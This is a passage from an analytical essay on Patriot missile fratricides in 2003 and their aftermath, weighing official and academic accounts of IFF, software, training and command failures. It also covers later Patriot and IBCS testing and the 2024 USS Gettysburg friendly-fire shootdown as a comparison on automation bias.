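These warnings closely match the later findings on training, but they did not include a prediction that a computer would mistake an aircraft for a missile, or an estimate of how often a crew would fail to catch such an error. Hawley later said that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but very weak at predicting when those errors will happen or how many there will be.

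In the 1994 report, Hawley also proposed letting operators change how they divided the work with the computer as conditions changed. For example, they could identify tracks almost manually and still let the computer handle the engagement automatically once an identity was settled. This might have helped in 2003 by keeping people involved in the judgement that went wrong, without making them do the rapid calculations needed to hit a missile.

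He was unsure whether such flexibility would work, so his team was building a simulator to find out. The simulator would run on a personal computer, let researchers vary the level of automation, and record how operators performed. The sponsor ended the contract for lack of money almost a decade before the invasion, with the simulator unfinished. The Army lost a cheap way to study its operators, although it is unclear from the plans whether the experiments would have included false tracks.

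### Above the crew

McCarthy used a method devised by Nancy Leveson, an MIT specialist in system safety who supervised his thesis. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which every level of an organisation should set limits on the level below and get feedback on whether they work. Accidents happen when nobody sets the necessary limits, people do not follow them, or a decision-maker misunderstands the situation. Traditional investigations instead trace an accident back through a chain of failures and often stop at an operator's mistake.

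McCarthy drew the organisation around the Tornado as a hierarchy. The combined headquarters in Qatar was at the top, with separate air and land commands below it. The RAF wing at Ali Al Salem and the Patriot battalion were on the next level, and the aircraft and the battery were at the bottom. He then asked what each level should have done to keep a friendly aircraft safe.

He found flaws at every level above the crew:

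- **The combined headquarters** had no adequate policies for checking IFF, for keeping aircraft and missile batteries apart, or for limiting what Patriot would classify as an anti-radiation missile.
- **The air command** set approach procedures for Ali Al Salem that ignored the positions of the batteries.
- **The land command** did not give the battery a full picture of friendly air traffic. The two commands had exchanged liaison staff, but this appeared to have done little good.
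- **The Patriot battalion** let the battery operate with Mode 4 as its only means of identifying a friend, and did not tell it to narrow its missile criteria.
- **The RAF wing** tested Mode 4 on the ground but not the aircraft's other IFF modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. McCarthy points out that the battalion's commanders deliberately let the battery operate without it to protect the troops at Camp Doha from missiles. It is unclear whether anyone considered the added danger to aircraft. The commanders' decision left the Patriot crew to deal with that danger when the Tornado came in to land.

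McCarthy's analysis is weaker as evidence because it takes its facts from the British and Defense Science Board summaries. Some of it is conjecture. For example, he cites no source for his claim that the crew could have typed narrower missile criteria into the system if the battalion had sent them by voice. He also describes the air command as in charge of all air defences, but later says it had no direct control over the Patriots at Camp Doha. This discrepancy affects how much of the blame belongs to each command.

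An analyst using this method looks for inadequate control at every level, and McCarthy found some at each. The method does not show which flaw mattered most.

### How the three accounts divide responsibility

The accounts overlap most on software and training, and least on IFF.

| Possible cause | Defense Science Board | Hawley | McCarthy (Tornado only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponders and IFF | A main shortfall, already visible in exercises | Not part of the causal chain | Failed transponder, missing Mode 1 codes, incomplete checks |
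| Software | Too automatic for a sky full of friendly aircraft | Known classification faults, left for operators to handle | Missile criteria too broad for Iraq |
| Communications | Weak links across all US air defences | Command relationships need another look | No data link, and commanders who accepted the risk |
| Rules of engagement | Not assessed in the public findings | Not part of the causal chain | Part of the background to the crew's decision |
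| Crews | Trained to trust the software | Biased towards the machine by training and culture | Working from a wrong picture of the situation |

Each author's choice of causes partly reflects their job. The task force advised on equipment and gave it the most space. Hawley, a psychologist whom a general had asked about vigilance, wrote about operators and their training. McCarthy set out to study an organisation and wrote about its faults.

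None of the three emphasized the rules of engagement, although the RAF Board had listed them as a contributory factor. The rules let a poorly connected battery fire in self-defence based on its own computer's classification. Changing them would have required no new software or training, but a battery that waited for permission could have been defenceless against a real anti-radiation missile.

The Tornado was lost because several conditions held at once, and removing any one of a few of them might have saved it. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and narrower missile criteria probably would have too. Either problem can fully explain the shootdown, so the causes in the table can't be turned into shares of blame that add up to 100%.

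The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain. The published accounts do not say that the aircraft's transponder failed, and McCarthy did not study this shootdown. The task force's IFF finding is therefore much better supported as an explanation of the first loss than of the second.

### Would better crews have saved the aircraft?

In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that human control is effective only if the crew can get an adequate picture of the situation and has the expertise to understand what it means.

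The Tornado crew did not meet the first condition, and expertise alone could not have supplied the missing picture. Hours earlier, a more experienced crew might have insisted that someone find the Mode 1 codes, which it could have entered by hand. But the codes might not have helped, depending on how the transponder had failed. During the engagement, the crew's best chance was to wait for the computer to reclassify the aircraft. To do that, it would have had to know that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, and to go against its training, which taught it to engage early.

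The argument that a better crew could have prevented the shootdown is stronger for 2 April. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery's officers avoided the same mistake that night with the same kind of equipment, although they had more time. A director who remembered that the battery was in automatic mode could have asked for the track's flight data before releasing the launchers. Even then, he might have decided to fire at what looked like a missile seconds from impact.

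Hawley's team believed that training could improve these odds. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argued that more complex systems need more training and a different kind, so that operators understand how the system works rather than just learn habits.

By 2017, Hawley was less hopeful. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, the task force's call for more operator control could give crews a responsibility that even good ones would often fail to meet. He still supported highly automated air defence in some situations, if its users accepted that the system could be wrong and had developed real expertise.

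### How far the evidence goes

Much of the best evidence is classified, including the task force's full report and the Army boards' reports. The classified material might contain data on the crews' performance or reasons for giving some causes more weight than others.

Hawley accused the Army board of judging in hindsight when it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but his own team had the same problem, since it started with two known disasters and looked back for their causes. Vane's request had already named poor vigilance and excessive trust in automation, and the team's model ended with both. Vane may have understood the problem, or his request may have shaped the answer. Hawley had described the general hazards years before the shootdowns, which weakens this criticism somewhat but also gave him a long-held view to defend.

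Most of what the public knows about the human side of Patriot comes from him. He wrote or co-wrote the 1994 report, the 2005 technical report, the 2007 review and the later articles, so the agreement among them adds little support for his account. The RAF Board's criticism of the training and the task force's criticism of the operating philosophy support it better, because other people made those judgements.

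The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. The whole US Patriot force used the same software, doctrine and drills, and most batteries did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Crews with the same training also took part in nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The causal chain can therefore explain why an error was possible at any battery, but not why it happened at these batteries on these nights.

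The Defense Science Board counted 22 fire units from four other countries alongside up to 40 American ones. If the foreign crews had different training or used automatic mode less, comparing how they and the American crews handled false tracks could have shown whether the American approach made a difference. Neither the task force, in its public findings, nor Hawley, in his published accounts of his assessment, made that comparison.

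## What later Patriot tests showed about the repairs

Between 2006 and 2017 the Army ran operational tests on four new versions of Patriot's software. It also changed the firing controls and tried a new way for a battalion to direct its batteries. The Army could use the tests to see, without endangering a pilot, whether crews had become better at not firing at the wrong target.

### What the Army changed

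| Change | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Air Force approval for every engagement | Let people with a wider view of the airspace stop a wrong shot |
| Weapon Safe | Prevent any launch that an operator had not approved |
| Fire Coordination Center | Give the people deciding whether to fire a fuller picture |
| Post-Deployment Build 6 | Correct faults that the war had exposed |
| Training with surprises | Teach crews to notice when the computer is wrong |

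The Air Force's rule dated from the war and was a poor permanent answer, because a ballistic missile could arrive before the approval did.

Weapon Safe replaced the wartime practice of keeping launchers on standby. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley explained that it requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. He said it had the same effect as standby without the downside, but he did not say what the downside was. One likely advantage is that consent applies to a particular track, whereas an order to ready the launchers releases the whole queue. With Weapon Safe on, someone would still have had to approve the track that led to Nathan White's death.

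That person might still have consented. A crew that believes the symbol, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did, will consent to fire, so Weapon Safe protects aircraft only as well as the crew can judge tracks. It also weakens the defense against real missiles, because they now get through if the crew does nothing.

The Fire Coordination Center was an addition to the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it with the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, the room from which the ship's officers run an air battle. If the idea worked, soldiers there would take over firing decisions from the crews in the battery and battalion shelters. Hawley writes that by trying it, the air defence branch implicitly admitted that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job. The Army still had to show that a larger team would judge tracks more accurately and could do so in the seconds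 available.

The USS Vincennes, a Navy Aegis cruiser, had just such a room when it shot down the Iranian airliner. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews*, summarise more than ten years of Navy research that followed. The Navy concluded that good decisions depended on operators' grasp of the situation, which required deep technical and tactical expertise. Hawley and Mares took this to mean that marginally skilled operators would not achieve that grasp, whatever equipment they had.

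Post-Deployment Build 6 was a large software release. Raytheon described it as a mixture of planned improvements, users' requests and lessons from the Iraq war.

The training proposals came from the Defense Science Board, which wanted scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares warned against just copying the events of 2003 into a simulator, because those events were examples of a wider class and the next war would produce others. A crew that has rehearsed the case of an aircraft that looks like an anti-radiation missile as it comes in to land may learn to recognise that case and little else. Hawley and Mares wanted operators to keep to "a fine line between blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust". This is harder than making crews cautious, since a crew that mistrusts everything will let real missiles through.

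### A unit that trained without getting ready

Major General Robert Lennox, who succeeded Vane at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to stay on and evaluate the human side of the Limited User Test of Build 6. The researchers watched the test unit from the beginning, as its soldiers learned the new equipment and then practised together as crews from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006.

The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley does not publish the objectives or the scores. He faults trainers for focusing more on holding events than on what the soldiers could do afterwards, and for not concentrating on air battle operations, the unit's main task in the test. He also says the standards were inadequate, the teaching methods were inappropriate, and soldiers got poor feedback on their performance.

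Hawley and colleagues had already listed most of these faults among what they called "training demons" in a training report published in March 2006, while the unit was still preparing. They also named three obstacles to producing crews that could handle the unexpected: too little time in the job, poor training, and soldiers' weak motivation to develop as air defence professionals. They wrote that such crews would probably remain the exception unless the Army dealt with these obstacles.

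### Fratricides in the Build 6 test

DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, covered the test in its annual articles on Patriot, then titled *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. In August and September 2006, soldiers at Fort Bliss operated real Patriot equipment while a simulator fed it artificial targets. Testers at a centre in Colorado then checked whether Patriot could exchange information with other systems, and in November the unit ran its equipment in the field. Three live firings that autumn all hit their targets. According to DOT&E's article for 2007, the Army repeated some of the simulator testing in January and February.

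Hawley reports that fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were "still all-too-frequent during the test itself", and that many of the human problems of 2003 had returned, "with similar results". Yet the firings would have given commanders the same kind of reassurance as the test shots before the war.

His examples of the conditions are dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Each can lead to a shootdown. When the computer drops a friendly aircraft's track and picks the aircraft up again, the aircraft may lose the identity it had. When the computer wrongly matches two tracks, one object may get the other's label. A battery that loses its network connection is in much the same position as the one that fired on the Tornado.

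Hawley doesn't count these fratricides, the friendly aircraft that took part, or the wrong targets that crews refused. "All-too-frequent" could therefore describe three mistakes in thirty chances or in three hundred. It is also unclear how many of the mistakes began with the computer wrongly nominating a target and how many began with the crew.

DOT&E's article does not mention fratricide. It describes Patriot's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles as "mixed", without explaining whether Patriot missed hostile aircraft or shot at friendly ones. The omission is weak evidence against Hawley, because the article is a two-page summary mostly about hardware, and he was at the tests as an evaluator. His report that fratricides recurred is credible, but how often they recurred is unknown.

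DOT&E found progress on one of the Defense Science Board's complaints. Patriot shared information with other air defence systems markedly better than in the previous demonstration, in 2002, although some problems remained. But Build 6 increased the workload of some operators, and some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Because of limits in the test equipment, the tests could not answer some of the most useful questions. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time. Such a test could not recreate how two batteries had reinforced each other's mistake on 2 April 2003, or show whether a Fire Coordination Center would have caught it. In 2006, DOT&E also asked the Army to make its simulators model IFF. Without that, testers would have struggled to reproduce a friendly aircraft whose transponder did not respond.

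Raytheon reports that in one firing with Build 6 software, testers programmed an interceptor to miss so that the operators had to engage the target again. This tested whether operators would keep engaging a real target. Testers could have staged a similar event with a false target to test whether operators would hold fire.

### Why the test was hollow

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls a trial a "hollow test" if it meets a testing requirement but adds no knowledge of the system. Hawley applies the term to tests with badly prepared soldiers, because nobody can tell what caused the results.

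The Build 6 unit had failed to reach its objectives, so its mistakes could not fairly be blamed on the software or the Fire Coordination Center. If its crews had rejected twelve of twenty false tracks, for example, the new displays might have hidden the clues to the other eight, or the crews might never have learned to look for them. Better-trained soldiers might have rejected eighteen with the same software. Better statistical analysis afterwards could not separate the two explanations, because testers would need crews whose skill they had already measured, or crews of similar skill using the old software and the new.

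Hawley also saw "a great deal" of re-scripting in the Build 6 test, as planners worked around the unit's weaknesses. If a crew cannot cope with a crowded sky, planners can thin it out so that the test runs to the end, but the resulting data will describe a situation the crew could manage.

Poor preparation probably inflated the number of wrong engagements beyond what a competent crew would have committed, while re-scripting probably reduced it by removing some of the occasions for them. Nobody can say which effect was larger. The fratricides are still significant because they occurred in a test that planners had already made easier.

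The unit's weakness can also be treated as a finding. Staff at a facility that gave Patriot crews advanced training told Hawley's team that crews often arrived needing extensive remedial work first. If ordinary units were no better prepared, the Build 6 crews were a fair sample of the soldiers who would use the system in a war. The test would then be useful evidence of how Build 6 was likely to perform in wartime, though it would show little about what the system could do with skilled crews.

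### Release now, fix the training later

After the test, Hawley's team came under what he calls "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of Build 6, meaning the Army would approve the software on the promise that someone would fix the remaining problems later. The request for release contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly left out the human problems, although the Army's board of inquiry had blamed similar problems for the deaths in 2003.

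A reasonable argument for releasing Build 6 early is that it corrected known faults, and holding it back would have left crews with the older software. Hawley objected to the promise. Earlier tests and the war had already revealed similar problems, and the Army had not yet acted on them.

The Army's rules made the promise easier to keep for equipment than for training. The Army's independent evaluator monitored the progress of the "get well" plans that programme managers had to produce for hardware faults. But programme managers did not run training. The Training and Doctrine Command was responsible for the schools, and Forces Command and other major commands for training in units. The evaluator could tell these commands about a problem, but they did not have to plan a remedy or even acknowledge the warning. Apparently only the Army's operations staff could order them to do so.

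The Army Evaluation Center's assessment found, as DOT&E's did, that Build 6 demanded more of operators than the current standard. Hawley concluded that if training stayed the same, Patriot had become too complex for its crews to use effectively. An evaluator could have insisted on a repair schedule for a radar that overheated, but could only send a warning about a crew that could not tell an aircraft from a missile.

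### A training method that found few takers

Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to show what better training might look like. They tested stand-alone training equipment and prototype lessons, with experienced soldiers as instructors, on an operational Patriot unit. The method centered on deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on specific weaknesses and get expert feedback, rather than just rehearsing a drill until it is fast.

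According to the title of the team's report, a demonstration of this kind took place in the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the battalion Riggs had joined in Kuwait.

Hawley reports positive results on all the team's criteria but gives no scores. The criteria were what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. The results support the claim that the method was practical, but they do not show how many more wrong tracks a crew would refuse after the course or how long the benefit would last.

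By Hawley's account, the air defence community liked the equipment, and units became able to acquire it. But the Army did little to follow up on deliberate practice, which the researchers considered the most important part.

A later study from another part of the Army, *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), found that Patriot courses still broke the job down into individual tasks. The researchers' own observations of training at the Air Defense School supported this, though they relied heavily on Hawley's work to explain why it was a problem. A soldier can learn each task separately without learning how the crew should decide that the computer is wrong. They also cited a prediction that operators' skills would decline quickly without use. The school approved their plan to analyze Patriot's air battle training in a different way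 that would also examine teamwork and expertise.

### Builds 6.5, 7 and 8

Developmental testing of the next release, Build 6.5, provided the clearest public evidence that the Patriot system still made the kind of mistake that contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. In ground tests in late 2008, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should not have, and failed to engage some real threats, according to DOT&E's article for 2009. DOT&E gives no numbers and does not say what part, if any, operators played.

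A trial of procedures in May 2009 suggests that practice had fallen far behind the software. Of 102 tasks that the Army considered critical, it confirmed the existing procedures for only 19, made minor changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test 18.

The Limited User Test of Build 6.5 ran from November 2009 to July 2010 and used two linked simulators for the first time. The battalion could see a combined picture from two batteries, so testers could study how one battery's error might spread. DOT&E did not indicate in its published summary whether they did, but it concluded that the system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training. J. Michael Gilmore, then the head of DOT&E, said after Patriot's latest user test that the system required "a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard".

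His wording leaves open whether the standard was too low or the system too complicated. The Army could in principle have raised the standard or simplified the system. In Hawley's experience, design changes kept creating new training needs, so even a successful repair could widen the gap for a while.

The Army tested Build 7 from May 2012 to January 2013. Before the test, many of the unit's experienced operators had transferred to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E thought the transfers were understandable, but they left the unit with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill. In its final public assessment, DOT&E concluded that training remained inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the tests of Builds 6 and 6.5. It asked the Army to use test units with a mix of skill similar to that of the operational force.

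During a live firing in August 2012, a mistake by the test staff let the Patriot crews hear the range's communications as the targets launched. DOT&E did not know whether this affected the results, but it removed some of the crews' doubt about whether an object on the screen was real, and a test of judgement has to preserve that doubt. DOT&E recommended that future tests launch targets without notice, at any point within a long period.

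Hawley wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that, over years of testing, incidents like those of 2003 had recurred when tests departed from their scripts. This fits what he had reported from the Build 6 test ten years earlier, but both accounts come from the same observer.

Build 8 was meant to reduce false tracks and identify aircraft better, including through Mode 5, a newer form of encrypted IFF. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* report for 2015 had warned that Build 7's problems, including those with training, could carry over unless the Army corrected them. Build 8's operational test ran from October 2016 to November 2017. Patriot hit all five of its live targets, but DOT&E again reported that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements.

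In its 2018 article, the office judged Build 8 at least as effective as Build 7 but also reported new problems in how people and equipment worked together. The details are in a classified report. If Build 8 did reduce false tracks, pilots were safer because the computer would have proposed fewer wrong targets, even if crews had become no better at refusing the ones that remained.

DOT&E consistently criticized training across four tests and more than a decade, but its criticism does not measure identification errors. The office does not publicly define "complex engagements," so it may have meant crews that struggled against many missiles at once, crews that fired on friendly aircraft, or both.

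In 2003 a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. By 2006 the Army had not yet flown a required test against a realistic missile of that type, because the Navy target it had obtained went to a higher-priority project. DOT&E was still asking for the test in its 2017 article, partly to check the Army's simulations.

DOT&E had also recommended in its 2005 article that the Army test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Such exercises would resemble the skies over Iraq in 2003 more closely than any other test setting. That recommendation was still open in 2017 too. The request for simulators that model IFF was still open in 2012 but was off the list of outstanding items by 2013.

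### The networked Patriot, to 2026

The Army's broader solution to the isolation of Patriot batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that connects Patriot radars and launchers with other equipment. Soldiers follow the air battle and direct engagements from shared operations centres. The network includes Sentinel air-surveillance radars, which could help a crew check a doubtful track more independently than a second Patriot radar would. With such a network, the crew at Camp Doha might have seen that other units were already tracking a friendly aircraft.

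More information also gives decision-makers more to judge, and Cobb and colleagues reported concern that combining so many sensors and weapons could overwhelm them at every level. They also expected a long transition during which soldiers would work on both old and new equipment.

The Army completed the first full operational test of IBCS in October 2022, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, but the evaluation is classified. In the following year's article, DOT&E kept its assessment and still asked the Army to correct the deficiencies it had found, which it did not name publicly. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers used the network to shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025. Like the earlier firings, this showed that a crew could hit targets the testers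 had assigned to it.

The Army is also replacing Patriot's radar and tested prototypes of the new one from July to December 2024. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* states that the trial yielded useful data on aircraft and similar threats. Because the simulations were not valid for the purpose, the trial gave no insight into the radar's effectiveness against ballistic missiles or its ability to survive anti-radiation missiles, the two types of missile that Patriot mistook aircraft for in 2003.

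DOT&E's public articles on the four Patriot tests, IBCS and the new radar include no rejection rate or count of friendly aircraft engaged. Testers may by now be measuring how often crews accept wrong targets, since they have linked simulators and know the true identity of every simulated object, and Hawley could see fratricides happening in the Build 6 test. Any such figures, if they exist, are in the classified reports.

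DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate article on Patriot among the Army programmes. In the introduction, the office promises to study how usable military systems are and how much workload, fatigue and frustration they cause, and says surveys are "often the only means" of doing so. Surveys may be the only way to measure frustration, but testers can count misidentifications by comparing what the crew did with what was in the sky. The Army planned to test the new radar again during the 2026 fiscal year, before sending two specially configured sets to Guam, and DOT&E intends to report its findings in another classified report.

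## Whether experiments and later shootdowns show the same pattern

The Patriot shootdowns involved one weapon, one army and one short war, so they can't show by themselves whether other crews would have made the same mistakes. Research on how people use automation offers a distant comparison, and the US Navy's Aegis combat system, which does much the same job as Patriot from a ship, offers a closer one. In December 2024 the crew of an Aegis cruiser fired on two American jets they had mistaken for missiles.

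### Drivers and missile crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews cases of people relying too much on machines. The research it cites on individual users is mostly about cars that can steer or brake for themselves while a driver supervises. A Patriot operator likewise supervises an automated system.

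Drivers who learned such a system only by using it sometimes misunderstood or misused it after a few trips. Those who trusted it could take longer to react in an emergency, or ignore warnings. In at least one study, people who had first used a more capable system trusted other, possibly less capable systems just as much. Trust also did not simply rise with experience, since people who knew a little about a technology could be overconfident, while those who knew nothing about it might fear or reject it.

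If missile crews behave as drivers do, training in simulators could lead them to trust the system too much. When every missile symbol in an exercise stands for a missile, the crew is training on a more reliable system than the one it will use in war. But this is an inference from drivers, who can look through the windscreen to check what the car is doing, while a Patriot crew sees little except what the system displays.

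A laboratory experiment on target identification could come closer, because the experimenter could count how often people rejected wrong labels. The result would still be hard to apply to combat. Volunteers in no danger may be more willing to wait and check than a crew that expects to be hit within seconds, but they may check less carefully because nobody dies if they are wrong. They are also unlikely to be at the end of a nine-hour watch or to have a commander who has told them to fire early.

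Rare errors are also hard to study. If one label in 100 were wrong, each volunteer would have to judge 2,000 tracks to see 20 wrong ones. An experimenter therefore has good reason to make errors more common, but volunteers who keep seeing errors will learn to look for them. They could then reject labels much more often than a crew that has rarely seen the machine fail.

### Army and Navy practice

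Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with Aegis to see how an organisation shapes its users' trust. Both systems offer manual or automatic identification and semi-automatic or automatic engagement. Aegis crews turn on the automatic functions through settings called doctrines. For example, one doctrine sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area, and another removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter.

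By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this guidance, drill-based training and the success of 1991 together produced a bias towards the system. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved a wrong track. They do not say which incidents, but the Tornado shootdown fits this better than the one on 2 April.

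They found the opposite preference in the Navy. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might not be working properly and instructed crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

Under the same manual, if time was short and the correct reply did not come, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could therefore doubt the equipment, as the manual advised, and still treat silence as hostile. The rule would not have protected a friendly aircraft whose reply was lost, at least when the crew felt rushed. The rule may have changed by 2024.

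Kahn and colleagues did not claim that the Navy's approach was safe. As a counterexample, they cited the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, so they would have done better to trust the display. The comparison was published in November 2024, a month before a different mistake aboard another Aegis cruiser.

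### Two jets on approach to a carrier

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air and missile defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. The Navy published a redacted investigation of the shootdown a year later. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little training as a group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone else is making a mistake.

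On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Houthis retaliated sooner than Gettysburg's crew had expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, uses the redacted report to reconstruct what followed. By about 23:20 GMT, the early hours of 22 December in the Red Sea, the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. A few others were still flying, including fighters on defensive patrol, tankers and an E-2D radar plane. At 23:23 Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks. A minute later the ship announced by radio that it was engaging, and it fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile in what the crew believed was self-defence. It then fired another at the second track.

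Both tracks were F/A-18F Super Hornets on their way to land. The first was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone or cruise missile, until it turned towards them. They ejected and survived. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the second pilot accelerated, and the missile fired at the jet burned out its motor and passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

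On Gettysburg, the jets were labeled "unknown" rather than "friendly". Marine Corps Times' *five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. This belief did as much harm as the label, because anyone who held it would conclude that an unknown object heading for the carrier was a threat.

The published accounts don't establish whether the Aegis computer or a sailor first identified the jets as missiles. In 2003, the Patriot computer displayed a missile symbol and the crew had to decide whether to believe it. If Aegis displayed only "unknown", the computer failed to recognise the jets as friendly, but it was the crew who identified them as missiles. The Aegis crew would then have contributed more to the mistake than either Patriot crew did.

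### The ship's failing identification aids

Gettysburg had trouble with its data links, its radar picture and, worst of all, its IFF. Shukla cites the watch officer's logbook for an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. The equipment failed and had to be reset five more times in the final five hours before it. Nobody reported this to the strike group, although the group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship.

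TWZ quotes investigators as saying that old IFF data stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted Mode 5 did not appear, and replies were not matched with the shared radar tracks. A jet could therefore answer correctly without the crew seeing the reply. In the Tornado case, the fault was most likely in the aircraft, but the crew also saw no correct reply.

Link 16, the data link on which aircraft and ships report their positions to one another, had been unreliable for weeks. That night it was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT. It was apparently working again two hours before the shootdown, though how well is unclear. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D overhead was having radar trouble too. Gettysburg's crew was much better connected than the Patriot battery at Camp Doha, but several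 systems that might have corrected one another were degraded that night.

The sailors at the consoles did not know how poorly the IFF was working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over in the combat information centre while jets were returning, and that nobody had told its sailors about the fault. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

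The fault made an "unknown" label weaker evidence that a track was a missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile before anyone checks its IFF. If the display shows 99% of friendly replies, a track with no reply has about a 1% chance of being friendly. If the display misses half of the replies, the chance is one in three. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that believed the IFF was sound could feel almost certain that the track was a missile. A crew that knew about the fault would have had a strong reason to look for other evidence.

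### What the crew had practised

Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Shukla puts the share at 23% of flying days over the first three months of the deployment. Marine Corps Times reports that the cruiser and carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their days under way. By all three measures, the ship had worked little with the carrier aircraft it was defending.

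Their joint training before the deployment had been hurried. One strike group official told investigators he would have liked an exercise at sea longer than two days, because the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The group covered the required items and moved on. The Patriot crews had trained far more narrowly, on drills against missiles, and they too lacked practice with the disorderly traffic they would meet.

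Gettysburg also did not help plan the strike. Its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. During the night, commanders reassigned some returning strike jets to air defence, so aircraft that the cruiser might have expected to land stayed in the air.

The cruiser's captain was in charge of missile defence, while an officer on the carrier directed the fighters. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior says no. The cruiser's crew had to decide to fire, but the admiral and his staff had only a veto, much like an operator supervising Patriot in automatic mode. If the admiral and his staff noticed nothing or said nothing, the engagement went ahead.

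### Who objected, and when

The captain raised a concern before the shootdown, but it was about the plan rather than a target. He told investigators he had been surprised that strike jets were being reassigned to air defence, and he called his superiors about it.

Marine Corps Times reports that the first warning among the strike group's staff came at 23:25, when the legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain on duty gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

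There was some time to stop the second launch. WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) puts the gap between the two shots at 92 seconds. Shukla writes that the crew went through a "similar cycle" after another 40 seconds, which may be when the second engagement began rather than when the missile left the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, according to the investigation, the admiral should have stopped the second launch. It also quotes the finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

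The crew did reject a third target, another fighter. WHRO reports that the cruiser nearly fired on it before someone on board yelled "abort". Neither WHRO nor the other press accounts report that anyone on the ship objected before the first launch.

The three decisions were made under different conditions, so one refusal does not establish a 33% rejection rate. Before the decision about the third jet, a missile had hit one friendly aircraft and warnings were circulating. Echo Battery seems to have reacted similarly in 2003, when its officers held fire on fifteen apparent missiles the day after White's death. In both cases people became more sceptical after a disaster, so their later restraint is weak evidence of how they would have judged the first wrong target.

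### Why the Navy faulted the captain

Investigators judged the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also concluded that he could have understood and allowed for the ship's equipment faults and his watchstanders' weak proficiency. The Washington Times quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly, but does not list those data points.

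Hawley accused the Army board of judging in hindsight, and the same criticism applies here. The recorded times, given only to the minute, suggest that the captain had between a few seconds and two minutes after the ship detected the jets. But the Navy had a better case against him than the Army had against its tactical director. The ship's own log showed IFF failures from before the engagement, which a captain can learn about outside combat, and he also fired a second time.

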